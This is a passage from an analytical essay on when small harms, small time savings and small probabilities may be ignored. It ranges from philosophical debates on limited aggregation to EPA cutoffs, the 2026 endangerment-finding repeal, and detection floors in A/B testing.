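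Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument based on risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches.

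A defender could object to comparing one death with five million small risks. According to Tomlin, the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to explain why many people's complaints about a low risk of death should not be added together against one person's certain serious harm. But with Norcross's numbers, a rule based on this reasoning would save one person and let about five others die, only because nobody knew in advance who the five would be.

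The popular version of this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. In his blog post *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), he asks whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. In a follow-up, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), he argues that people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. He also argues that a value ranked strictly below another would never affect any decision, because some tiny effect on the higher value would always settle the matter first.

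That objection is strongest against a strict ranking of values. Under Voorhoeve's rule, a headache counts fully unless it competes with something much worse. But almost any choice slightly changes somebody's chance of dying, so a defender of the rule has to say how much weight to give a small chance of a large loss. Voorhoeve discusses only choices whose results are certain.

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) restates the stepwise argument with hot water. Boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture, boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is worse, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a vast number of people in mildly uncomfortable water, which by the same reasoning is worse than the original torture.

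One commenter on the essay replies that small discomforts never add up to agony, just as a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot dislodge an electron, though one gamma ray can. The commenter says that a speck of dust and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits. Another commenter adds that specks in separate eyes "never 'meet' to form a collective mountain of pain". Both are right that no speck victim experiences agony. Utilitarians can agree, because they claim only that the specks are worse in total.

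The point about nerves is the more serious challenge, because a sharp boundary in the brain might correspond to a sharp boundary in value and stop the stepwise argument. But that boundary would fall at some particular water temperature, and one person just above it would then matter more than any number of people a hundredth of a degree below it.

Voorhoeve's rule needs no such boundary. When two harms are close in severity, the number of people suffering each always counts, and the smaller harm is set aside only when it is far less severe than the other. The rule can therefore lead to a circle, favouring the mutilations over the death, the broken ankles over the mutilations and the headaches over the broken ankles, but the death victim over the headache sufferers. Tomlin thinks this is tolerable in a rule about whom to help, because no one should expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive.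 A circle is much harder to accept in a claim about which outcome is better.

### Combining groups

Defenders have more trouble when they combine choices. In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) argues that every limited view faces a dilemma. Some views let a losing group overtake a winning one even though the claims added to the winning group are more numerous and stronger than those added to the losing group. Others let two groups that lose in separate choices win when the choices are merged. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarises this dilemma but disputes that it is fatal.

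Tomlin supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that a mild impairment is not relevant to a death. A rescuer who can save either one dying person or ten people from severe impairment should then save the ten. But suppose that ten people facing mild impairment are added to each side, and that the rescuer counts a claim only if it is relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. The mild impairments on the dying person's side count, because they are compared with severe impairments, while those on the other side do not, because they are compared with a death. Adding the same claims to both sides can therefore reverse the decision.

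The rescuer could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on either side. That removes this problem but makes the verdict depend on packaging. Suppose that nine severe impairments are just too few to outweigh a death:

| Choice | Whom the rule helps | Whom it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First alone | 1 person facing death | 9 facing severe impairment |
| Second alone | 10 facing mild impairment | 1 facing severe impairment |
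| Both together | 10 facing severe impairment | 1 facing death and 10 facing mild impairment |

In the merged choice, the death makes the mild impairments irrelevant, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death. Everyone the rule helped when the choices were separate now loses. The rule fails the splitting test with only two decisions.

### What happens when the choice recurs

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, gave a further argument from risk that no limited view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, showed that similar arguments work without risk. We can easily reproduce the basic difficulty with the strengths used earlier if we add a broken leg with a strength of 2.

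Imagine 1,001 people and 1,001 occasions. On each occasion a different person is about to break a leg, and a rescuer can prevent it only by giving everyone else a mild headache for a day. A broken leg counts as a harm of 2 and a headache as a harm of 0.01. The bar is 1 percent of 2, or 0.02, so a rescuer who follows the rule ignores the 1,000 headaches and prevents the break. After all 1,001 occasions, each person has avoided one broken leg but had 1,000 headaches, a total harm of 10, and is worse off by 8 than if the rescuer had never acted. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't help, because everyone loses the same amount.

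Wu defends limited aggregation by rejecting the principles that connect what someone should do on each occasion with what they should do over time, partly because these principles conflict with common intuitions about parity. Two options are on a par when neither is better and a slight improvement to one would not settle the choice. For example, a lawyer might reasonably leave for a career in music, and later reasonably leave music for a law job slightly worse than the original. Sensible choices can end badly on many theories, so the broken legs do not show that limited aggregation is incoherent, although the 1,001 people would still want a different rule.

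A more practical defence assesses claims over a whole policy or a whole life. Each of the 1,001 people would then compare one broken leg with 1,000 headaches and prefer the broken leg, so their claims would not conflict. This defence suits contractualism, which tests general principles rather than single acts. Contractualism also lets each person add up her own losses, because it only forbids combining complaints from different people.

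Voorhoeve gives a related reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who objects that the rule would condemn health systems for treating minor ailments. An untreated cold occasionally becomes a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population some colds almost certainly will. A policy of ignoring colds therefore creates some strong claims, even though almost every cold gives rise to only a weak one.

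People can neglect their own small losses in the same way. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to zero. If he had looked at the whole series, he would have seen that he should stop much earlier.

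The whole-policy answer takes effort to apply, because someone has to foresee how often the choice will recur and who will bear the losses. Lundgren and Stefánsson thought that a *de minimis* rule would save no effort for someone who had much the same knowledge.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Cutoffs on probability need a separate defence, since a small chance of death is not a small loss. Adler's criticism of the one-in-a-million line used by regulators leaves open whether a better cutoff exists. Martin Smith, who gave the driving example, proposes judging risks by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by probability alone. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, as a fatal crash on an ordinary drive would. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery needs no such explanation, however unlikely the win was, because some ticket has to win. In Pruss's game of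 a million equally likely payouts, every payout is equally normal, so this approach gives no reason to discard any of them.

Abnormality does not accumulate as probability does, though. If a crash on any one trip is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a crash somewhere in 10,000 trips, even if its probability is substantial. Smith's approach can pass the splitting test, but only by ignoring the total risk as well as the risk of each trip.

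The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why it is hard to do without some limit on small probabilities. Suppose someone with one year to live can swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten good years. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but after 20,000 swaps the chance of surviving the year is about 1 in 490 million. Accepting them all seems reckless. Stopping at some point is timid, because it means refusing a prize ten times larger, or even a trillion times larger, to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The remaining option is to give up transitivity.

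A probability cutoff is a timid rule, since a tiny drop in probability at the cutoff removes an outcome's entire weight. The dilemma makes this easier to accept, because every alternative is also strange, but it does not help anyone decide where to set the cutoff. The rule also still faces Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection that its verdict depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes, as in Pruss's game.

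### Which conflicts permit it

Theories that let a decision-maker ignore a small claim do so in quite different circumstances:

| Theory | When a small claim gets no weight |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which maximises total well-being | Never |
| Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off | Never |
| Maximin, which helps the worst-off person as much as possible | When it belongs to anyone else, as with large claims |
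| Contractualism with no adding up | When any one person on the other side has a stronger complaint |
| Voorhoeve's rule | When a competing person's claim is far stronger |

None of these theories supports a fixed cutoff on size like the 0.05 in the example of the 60 minor values. Voorhoeve's bar rises and falls with the strength of the strongest competing claim. If the gain of 1 unit on the main value went to a single person and each loss of 0.02 to a different person, each loss would be 2 percent of the gain and pass the illustrative 1 percent bar. If the gain consisted of slight conveniences for thousands of people, the bar would be lower. The theory also applies only to people's claims, so it doesn't cover a value that nobody has a claim to.

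Voorhoeve's rule does permit ignoring small claims in the case of ambulance sirens. A crew racing to a cardiac arrest at night can disregard the sleep of everyone along the route, however many people wake up. A delivery company that used sirens to arrive two minutes earlier could not, because no customer's claim to a quick parcel is much stronger than a neighbour's claim to sleep. If the ambulances take the same street every night, each resident's losses add up over their life, and the service has to count them when it plans its routes. If each siren woke a different street, no resident would build up a strong claim, and the rule would let the service ignore the noise as long as lives were at stake.

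## Size and certainty cutoffs in regulation

Regulators often use the kind of fixed cutoff that none of these theories supports. For example, an official might license a food additive because it raises a heavy consumer's cancer risk by no more than one in a million, without first considering how strong the competing claims are. The usual defence is the practical one that a fixed cutoff saves time or keeps doubtful numbers out of the calculation. The strength of that defence depends on what the cutoff measures and what happens to the effects below it.

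### Cancer risks of one in a million

The one-in-a-million cutoff for lifetime cancer applies to added risk, meaning the difference an exposure makes. In an example from Adler, Jim has a 1 percent chance of cancer without exposure to some toxin and a 1.01 percent chance with it, so the toxin adds one in 10,000, a hundred times the cutoff. Adler listed several agencies that were comparing such figures with a fixed line in 2007:

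| Agency and subject | Whose added risk counts | Cutoff | What the cutoff decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), toxic air pollutants | The most exposed person | 1 in a million | Above it, EPA considers tightening existing limits |
| EPA, inactive waste sites | A person with the highest reasonable exposure | 1 in a million | Below it, EPA requires no clean-up |
| Food and Drug Administration, some carcinogenic additives | A consumer who eats more of it than 90 percent of people | 1 in a million | Above it, the additive gets no licence |
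| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole career | About 1 in 1,000 | Well below it, the agency does not regulate |

The cutoff applies to each person's risk, regardless of how many people share it. If all of the roughly 330 million Americans faced an added lifetime cancer risk of exactly one in a million, the exposure would be expected to cause about 330 cancers over their lifetimes, or about four a year. A thousand such exposures would add about one in 1,000 to each person's risk and cause about 330,000 cancers, even though each exposure would meet the cutoff.

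The same cutoff can therefore put small problems ahead of larger ones. Suppose a waste site adds a cancer risk of one in 100,000 for each of 200 neighbours. That risk is ten times the cutoff, but the site would be expected to cause only 0.002 cancers. An additive that gives heavy consumers a risk of one in a million, and the average American half that, would be licensed even though it would be expected to cause 165 cancers.

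Applying the cutoff to the most exposed person's risk makes the rule more cautious than these totals suggest. If the average person's exposure to a pollutant is a hundredth of the highest, the expected number of cancers across the country falls from 330 to about three. This protection is strongest for a factory whose neighbours breathe far more of its fumes than anyone else does, and much weaker for an ingredient that nearly everyone eats.

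The history of regulating toxic air pollution shows why an agency might still want a cutoff. According to *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a guide to the Clean Air Act by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the 1970 act told EPA to limit these pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Far more chemicals met the legal definition than EPA could analyse, and for many of them the only limit that seemed safe enough was zero. By 1990 the agency had issued only eight standards. Congress then listed 186 pollutants and told EPA to first set the limits that the best available technology could achieve, and review the remaining risk later.

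The one-in-a-million test for air pollutants is part of that later review. It determines which risks are reviewed again once controls are in place, so a mistake does less harm than it would if the test determined whether to control a pollutant at all. The waste-site cutoff has more serious consequences, because a site below it may get no clean-up.

Adler argues that tests of this kind have no basis in ideal moral theory, which sets rules for decision-makers who are fully rational and willing to follow them. Any defence of the tests must then rest on the limits of real officials, either their lack of time or their unreliability. Adler considers lack of time the more promising defence.

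The argument from unreliability is that officials cannot be trusted to apply a vague moral standard, so the law should give them a clear cutoff and let others check whether they followed it. Adler doubts that this is easy to check. Some cutoffs use vague phrases such as "reasonable certainty", and the numerical ones depend on a risk assessment that experts can dispute. An official who wants to approve a chemical can accept the one-in-a-million cutoff and argue for a lower estimate of exposure.

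For chemicals that do not cause cancer, regulators often set a limit by taking the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals and dividing it by a safety factor, typically 100. The method comes from a traditional view among toxicologists that each person has a physiological threshold below which a dose does nothing. If that is right, ignoring doses below the threshold does no harm, which is the strongest justification a cutoff can have. But the threshold applies to a person's total dose. If a regulator allowed ten products to contain the same chemical, each at the full limit, someone who used all ten would receive ten times the limit, and a safety factor of 100 would shrink to 10.

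### Small savings of time

Transport planners face a similar question when they decide whether a road is worth building. Much of a road's benefit is the time it saves, which planners convert into money. According to Bates and Whelan's *Size and Sign of Time Savings* (2001), the conventional British approach has been to value every minute at the same rate, whether a traveller saves one minute or thirty. Vocal critics, whose arguments Welch and Williams discussed in 1997, thought small savings should count for less or for nothing.

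The splitting test shows what would happen if small time savings counted for nothing. Suppose commuters make a million trips a year on a route and value their time at 5 pence a minute, close to the figure Bates and Whelan calculated for commuting. A scheme that shortens each trip by 20 minutes is worth £1 million a year. Ten schemes that save 2 minutes each have the same effect together. Under a rule that ignores savings of less than 5 minutes, the ten schemes are worth nothing and none gets built. The rule would also count no loss from ten new sets of traffic lights that each delayed drivers by 2 minutes.

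Giving small savings half their value reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it, since the ten schemes would be worth £500,000 and the single one £1 million. Let f(x) be the value of saving x minutes. For the total to be the same however planners divide a saving, f(x + y) must equal f(x) + f(y) for any x and y. If a longer saving is never worth less than a shorter one, the only functions that satisfy this have the form f(x) = kx, which is a constant rate per minute.

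Bates and Whelan list five objections to the constant rate. The most intuitive is that small amounts of time are less useful, because nobody can do much with two minutes. The situation resembles that of the butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Suppose a commuter can use spare time only in blocks of 10 minutes, and is equally likely to have any amount between 0 and 10 minutes left over. Saving 2 more minutes then has a 1-in-5 chance of completing a block, so its expected value is a fifth of a block, the same as under the constant rate. This defence of the constant rate fails for travellers whose spare time is always the same, such as someone who takes a fixed hourly connection and already has 30 minutes to wait.

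The second objection is that travellers may not notice small time savings, and that society should not value what the people affected cannot notice. The ten schemes answer this well, because commuters would notice arriving home 20 minutes earlier.

Another objection is that small savings often make up much of a scheme's benefit, so a small measurement error could mean that the scheme helps nobody. If a traffic model estimates a saving of 2 minutes on each of the million trips when the true saving is 1.5 minutes, it values the scheme at £100,000 a year instead of £75,000. That is a serious error and, if the model makes it everywhere, it will not cancel out across schemes. But recording zero would understate the saving by 1.5 minutes, three times the model's error, so planners would do better to correct the model.

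The remaining objections to counting small time savings at full value are that it inflates the case for building, often for roads, and that people mind losing time more than they like gaining it. The first assumes that small savings are not real benefits, so it depends on the earlier objections. Accepting the second would cause problems throughout the accounts. If a lost minute counted for more than a gained one, closing a road and reopening it would register as a net loss even if every journey ended up as long as before.

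Some survey evidence supports the critics. A 1999 report by the consultancies Accent and Hague Consulting Group found that saving five minutes had negligible value on journeys unrelated to work, although it did not recommend using different values in appraisals. The consultants had asked travellers to choose between pairs of journeys that differed in time and cost from the one they were making. Bates and Whelan re-analysed more than 22,000 of these choices and rejected the finding that people value gains less than losses. They agreed that the data "undoubtedly" implied a lower value for small savings, but were less sure how to interpret this result.

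The survey used larger time changes for people on longer journeys, and travellers on longer and more expensive journeys also tended to value their time more. Some of the apparent effect of a small saving could therefore have come from the journey being short. After allowing for this, Bates and Whelan still found that value did not rise in a straight line with the size of the change.

Surveys like this also ask people to imagine a single trip, whereas a road changes journeys for decades. A commuter who would pay nothing to save two minutes tomorrow may still adjust when she leaves home or where she works over the years. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2013), in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel*, reviewed the policies of eleven governments and the treatment of small time changes in choice surveys since the 1960s. They concluded that there was a strong case for going back to data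 on travellers' actual choices.

Even good evidence that people ignore two minutes would not settle which rate planners should use, because it would show how travellers judge one small change, and the planner is responsible for all ten. A planner could keep a 5-minute cutoff but apply it to the total saving since some starting date. The first two schemes would then get no credit, and the third would get credit for all six minutes. The total would be right, but the value of each scheme would depend on the order in which they were counted.

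### A small share of the world's emissions

A much larger dispute about small effects began on February 12, 2026, when EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, which said that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. Every federal limit on those gases from vehicles depended on the finding, and EPA repealed the limits too.

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), a summary of the legal case, gives two separate grounds for the repeal. The main ground is that the Clean Air Act does not authorize the agency to limit vehicle emissions in order to address global climate change. The other is that the agency's regulations "have not and cannot have any material impact" on climate change and are therefore futile. Only the second ground relies on a size cutoff, and a court could uphold the repeal on the first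 without deciding whether the effect was too small to matter.

For the futility argument, EPA estimated what would happen if all emissions from American road vehicles stopped. Its figures, as reported in Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim*, were roughly these:

| | 2027 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from US road vehicles, million tons a year | 1,630 | 1,390 | 1,380 |
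| Share of world emissions | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Warming avoided | – | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |
| Share of projected warming | – | 2% | 3% |
| Sea-level rise avoided | – | 0.09 cm | 1.4 cm |

EPA considered even these estimates dramatically too high because its standards covered only new vehicles, so it also halved them, to about 0.007°C by 2050 and 0.019°C by 2100. It concluded that neither the original nor the halved effects would make a material difference to health or welfare. It left out effects such as floods and heat waves, which it considered speculative and the result of many causes.

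The best defence of this reasoning is that a regulator should not impose large costs for almost no result. EPA estimated that the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. If the limits would barely change the climate, a reader may reasonably wonder whether Congress wanted Americans to pay that much for them. But this is an argument for comparing the benefit with the cost. The agency can't make that comparison if it has already treated the benefit as zero, because a zero benefit wouldn't justify even a one-dollar cost.

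The futility argument also fails the splitting test. If 0.037°C is 3 percent of the projected warming, about 33 sources of that size would account for all of it, or roughly 1.2°C. A regulator who examined them one at a time could call each one immaterial and limit none of them. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, which published the Columbia Law School reply, makes the same point about EPA's logic and notes that only four countries (China, India, Russia and the United States) emit more carbon dioxide from all their activities than American road vehicles do.

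A cutoff on share also makes the result depend on what everyone else does. In EPA's projection, annual emissions from American vehicles fall by about 15 percent between 2027 and 2100, but their share of the world total rises from 4 percent to 10 percent because other emissions fall much further. EPA did not name a numerical cutoff. If it had chosen 5 percent, the vehicles would have gone from immaterial to material even though they emitted less, because a share cutoff allows more emissions when the world total is higher.

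Temperature is also an awkward unit for judging size, because few people can picture what 0.037°C does and the number looks close to zero. The Sabin Center used a method from other researchers to estimate that this much warming would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented heat and kill about 1.5 billion more coral colonies on the Great Barrier Reef in each mass bleaching. It also multiplied the vehicles' emissions in 2027 by EPA's own 2023 estimate of the damage per ton, and got about $415 billion.

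That last figure, which works out at about $255 a ton, is the long-run cost of one year's emissions. It adds up the damage those emissions do over many future years, discounting later damage at 2 percent a year, and a higher discount rate would make it smaller. It also covers all emissions from American road vehicles, whereas limits on new vehicles would prevent only some of them. Still, a tenth of the figure would be more than $40 billion for a single year's emissions, which is hard to describe as trivial. The Sabin Center adds that EPA's halving understated the standards' effect, since most vehicles on the road by 2050 would have been subject to them.

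Limits on American vehicle emissions could reduce climate change even though they could not stop it. The Columbia Law School reply cites scientific bodies that expect every additional increment of warming to make the harm worse, so a partial reduction still helps, whereas a bucket brigade too small to save a burning house may achieve nothing. The reply also points to the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which called American vehicle emissions a "meaningful contribution" to the problem. However, the court was deciding whether Massachusetts had the right to sue, and the Sabin Center accepts that the legal threshold may be different when the question is what EPA must regulate. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), also examines the possible conflict with that decision.

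Opponents challenged the repeal within days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Harvard EELP lists challengers that include public health groups, 18 young people, an association of electric transport companies, and 24 states joined by a dozen cities and counties. In April the states and a group of environmental and health organisations also asked EPA to reconsider, because the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after the public comment period closed.

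The futility analysis has become part of that procedural dispute. On July 29 most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, complaining that EPA had replaced the analysis in its original proposal with a new one that used methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* but considers it a delaying tactic. On April 22 the court had already put off scheduling the main arguments until it dealt with earlier motions (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). There was still no schedule in mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

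In *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, Chemnick (2026) reported in August that EPA was widely expected to use the reasoning of the vehicle repeal to end its limits on carbon from power plants. The White House had been reviewing that plan since May. Chemnick suggested that the delay might be strategic, because the government was due to tell the Supreme Court in October that EPA, not the states, was the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. If EPA uses the futility argument again, it will have compared emissions from vehicles and power plants separately with global emissions, without adding the two together.

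### Health benefits without a price

In January 2026, a month before the endangerment repeal, EPA applied a cutoff on certainty when it issued new pollution limits for combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines that generate electricity in many power plants. For decades, its analyses of such rules had estimated how many deaths and illnesses cleaner air would prevent, and what people would pay to prevent them. In its analysis of the turbine rule, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can damage the heart and lungs. It would still estimate the tons of pollution.

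EPA said it had stopped pricing the benefits because its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Each figure depended on uncertain estimates of how many deaths a given concentration of pollution causes, how much people value a lower risk of death, and how much to discount future benefits. EPA especially criticized a shortcut that applied the same national average benefit to every ton of pollution, even though a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It said it would resume pricing the benefits once it was "confident enough" in the modelling, but did not say how much confidence that would take.

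EPA did not hold costs to the same standard. For smaller turbines, it lacked the data to estimate the cost of the controls it expected owners to use, so it used the cost of a different system and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs and quantifies none of it.

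The turbine rule shows the effect of this difference in both directions, because it tightened the limits for some turbines and relaxed them for certain large, efficient ones. EPA estimated that the relaxed limits would save owners between $53 million and $106 million, mostly in fuel, at a 3 percent discount rate. The tighter limits would cost about $19 million, so the whole rule appeared to save between $34 million and $87 million. But by 2032 the relaxed limits would also add between 282 and 563 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both ozone and fine particles. The total includes the fuel savings but not the harm from this extra pollution, which EPA reported only in tons.

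The health effects EPA left out in this case may be small. EPA's yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to anything from about 765 tons less nitrogen oxide to about 220 tons more, depending on how many large turbines companies build. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that an analysis of the 2024 proposal put its long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, but that estimate was for an earlier version of the rule. The decision matters more for future rules that would substantially cut particle pollution. When EPA tightened its national standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

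A benefit can still count in law when the agency gives it no dollar value. Arnold & Porter explain that the Clean Air Act mostly requires EPA to set limits according to health or available technology, without weighing costs against the dollar value of health. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost at all when it sets national air-quality standards. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit analyses, but courts do not enforce those orders, and the turbine limits did not depend on the analyses. Resources for the Future agrees that the analyses often cannot be the legal basis for a decision but considers them critical to how the agency justifies its rules in public. They also help officials choose between alternatives, and an official who compares two options by net cost will count the fuel savings but not the unpriced asthma attacks.

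### Clean air below the standard

EPA also questioned whether cleaner air brings much benefit in places that already meet the national standard. It described the standard as the accepted line between clean air and unacceptable pollution, and said it might be appropriate to treat effects below that line separately. It promised to investigate this before estimating such benefits again, even for informational purposes. It argued that the evidence is weaker at low concentrations and that more of the country now has air that clean.

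Resources for the Future replies that the standard is a policy decision, not a level at which harm stops. In 2024 EPA said that evidence continued to support a straight-line relationship between long-term exposure and deaths, with no threshold, although it acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms per cubic metre. Some studies have found that each microgram does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones.

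EPA also lowered the standard from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, and in June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to revoke the change, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. A town with 11 micrograms met the standard before the change and failed it afterwards. If EPA had given no value to improvements below the old standard, it would have counted no benefit from reducing that town's level from 11 to 9 before the change and the full benefit afterwards, even though the reduction would have had the same effect on residents' health.

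The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, is more sympathetic to EPA's doubts. It notes that estimates of deaths from fine particles depend on observational studies, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to breathe dirty air. Other differences between clean and polluted places could explain part of the link. EPA also treats all fine particles alike, though soot from diesel engines may be much more harmful than dust from an unpaved road. The institute argues that, given these uncertainties, regulating fine particles may do more harm than good in many parts of the country.

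Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for the study of regulation at George Washington University, thinks the old method exaggerated the benefits. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, published in The Regulatory Review, she notes that reductions in fine particles account for half of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation, which she finds hard to believe. She blames EPA's habit of choosing cautious assumptions whenever it is uncertain. Because the errors compound, an analyst who sets each of four inputs 50 percent too high and multiplies them gets a result about five times too large.

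Dudley also objects that EPA used the same value for every death avoided, though many of those people are old and may live only a little longer. But she opposes removing the benefits from the analysis. She wants the agency to give its most likely estimate with a reasonable range around it, and to fund research on which particles cause the harm. Milford (2026), in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, likewise sees the change as a break with decades of the agency's own work comparing benefits with costs.

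If the critics are right that the old figures were too high, the correct response is to lower them. Zero would be the right estimate only if fine particles did no harm at the concentrations in question, which EPA did not claim. The same analysis links long-term exposure to premature death, particularly in people with chronic heart or lung disease.

### Recording a range

An analyst can represent an uncertain benefit as a range of possible values, with some indication of how likely each one is. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million and reduce fine particles in areas that already have fairly clean air, where scientists disagree about whether the particles are harmful. The analyst values each death avoided at $10 million. This figure summarises what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not a price on anyone's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk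 of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The analyst then sets out three possibilities, with illustrative probabilities:

| Effect of particles at these levels | Probability | Deaths avoided | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | $0 | −$100 million |
| Weak | 50% | 10 | $100 million | $0 |
| Strong | 30% | 30 | $300 million | +$200 million |

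The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 = $140 million. After subtracting the $100 million cost, the rule is worth $40 million on average, with a one-in-five chance of losing the whole cost. An official who saw only the cost and a blank space for the benefit would see a loss of $100 million, the worst and least likely of the three results.

A reader who distrusts the probabilities can calculate what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost. The benefits equal the cost if the rule prevents ten deaths. If the odds of a weak effect versus a strong one stay at five to three, the average benefit exceeds the cost as long as the chance of no effect is below about 43 percent. Someone who thinks particles are probably harmless at these levels can reject the rule on that basis, and others can see that the disagreement is about the chance of no effect.

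Real analyses have more than three possibilities. A computer can draw a random value for each uncertain input, such as the death rate per microgram or the value of a lower risk, and calculate the benefit. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the benefit falls below any given amount. Resources for the Future notes that EPA's software has routinely produced such percentiles for the number of illnesses and deaths and for their money value. The agency also recalculated its results under different assumptions, including different concentrations below which particles might do no harm. When it could not tell which of two major studies was more likely to be right, it reported a separate estimate from each and warned readers not to average them.

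This weakens EPA's complaint about false precision but doesn't fully answer it. A press release that quotes "up to $46 billion" gives only the top of the range, and many readers never reach the tables behind it. The agency could have fixed that by presenting its results differently. A range can also mislead if the analyst chose cautious values for all the inputs, because then even the bottom of the range may be too high.

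Ranges are most useful when there are many decisions to add up. Suppose EPA considers 25 rules like the one in the example. If the benefits are left blank, the recorded total is a loss of $2.5 billion, although the expected result is a gain of $1 billion. The uncertainty in that gain depends on whether the rules share the same source of doubt. For one rule, the standard deviation of the benefit is about $111 million. If the errors in the 25 estimates are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is about $560 million. If every estimate depends on whether particles do harm in fairly clean air, the estimates are all too high or all too low, and the standard deviation of the total is about $2.8 billion.

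In the second case the expected gain is the same, but there is a one-in-five chance that all 25 rules achieve nothing and the whole $2.5 billion is wasted. The agency then has good reason to pay for research on the shared question before it issues all the rules. An analysis with 25 blank spaces would not show how much that research was worth.

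## Statistical significance and the decision to launch a change

Companies that test changes to their websites and apps usually decide in advance how confident they need to be, whereas EPA left this open for the benefits of cleaner air. The companies use significance tests, which are probably the most common certainty cutoff, and a large company may run thousands of them a year.

### The detection floor

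Suppose a music service wants to know whether a new home screen changes how long people listen. It picks users at random, gives half of them the new screen, and compares the two groups' average listening times. Companies call this an A/B test. The averages would differ slightly even if the screen had no effect, because the groups contain different people. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error, σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of listening time among users and n is the number of users in each group.

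A result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the screen had no effect, chance alone would produce such a result 5 percent of the time.

A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Experimenters usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power. That takes another 0.84 standard errors, since an estimate falls short of the truth by more than that 20 percent of the time. The smallest effect that the test is likely to find, its detection floor, is therefore

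floor ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n) = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

If users listen for an average of 100 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 100 minutes, an experiment with 627,200 users in each group has a standard error of about 0.18 minutes and a floor of 0.5 minutes, or 0.5 percent. Lowering the floor to 0.2 percent would take 3.92 million users in each group, because halving the floor requires four times as many users.

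Effects below the floor sometimes reach significance. In the smaller experiment, a true loss of 0.2 percent would reach it about one time in five.

### How "not significant" becomes "no effect"

Suppose the estimate is a loss of 0.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, which covers the effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 0.55 percent to a gain of 0.15 percent. The result isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss more than twice as large as the estimate. The team still has to decide whether to launch the screen, and seeing "no significant change" on the results page makes it easy to treat listening time as unaffected.

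In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg describes two rules that teams at Spotify use. Under the first, a team launches a change if it finds no evidence of harm. Under the second, it launches only if it finds evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated amount. New teams usually start with the first rule because it takes less planning, and Schultzberg thinks this rule is clearly better than not checking at all.

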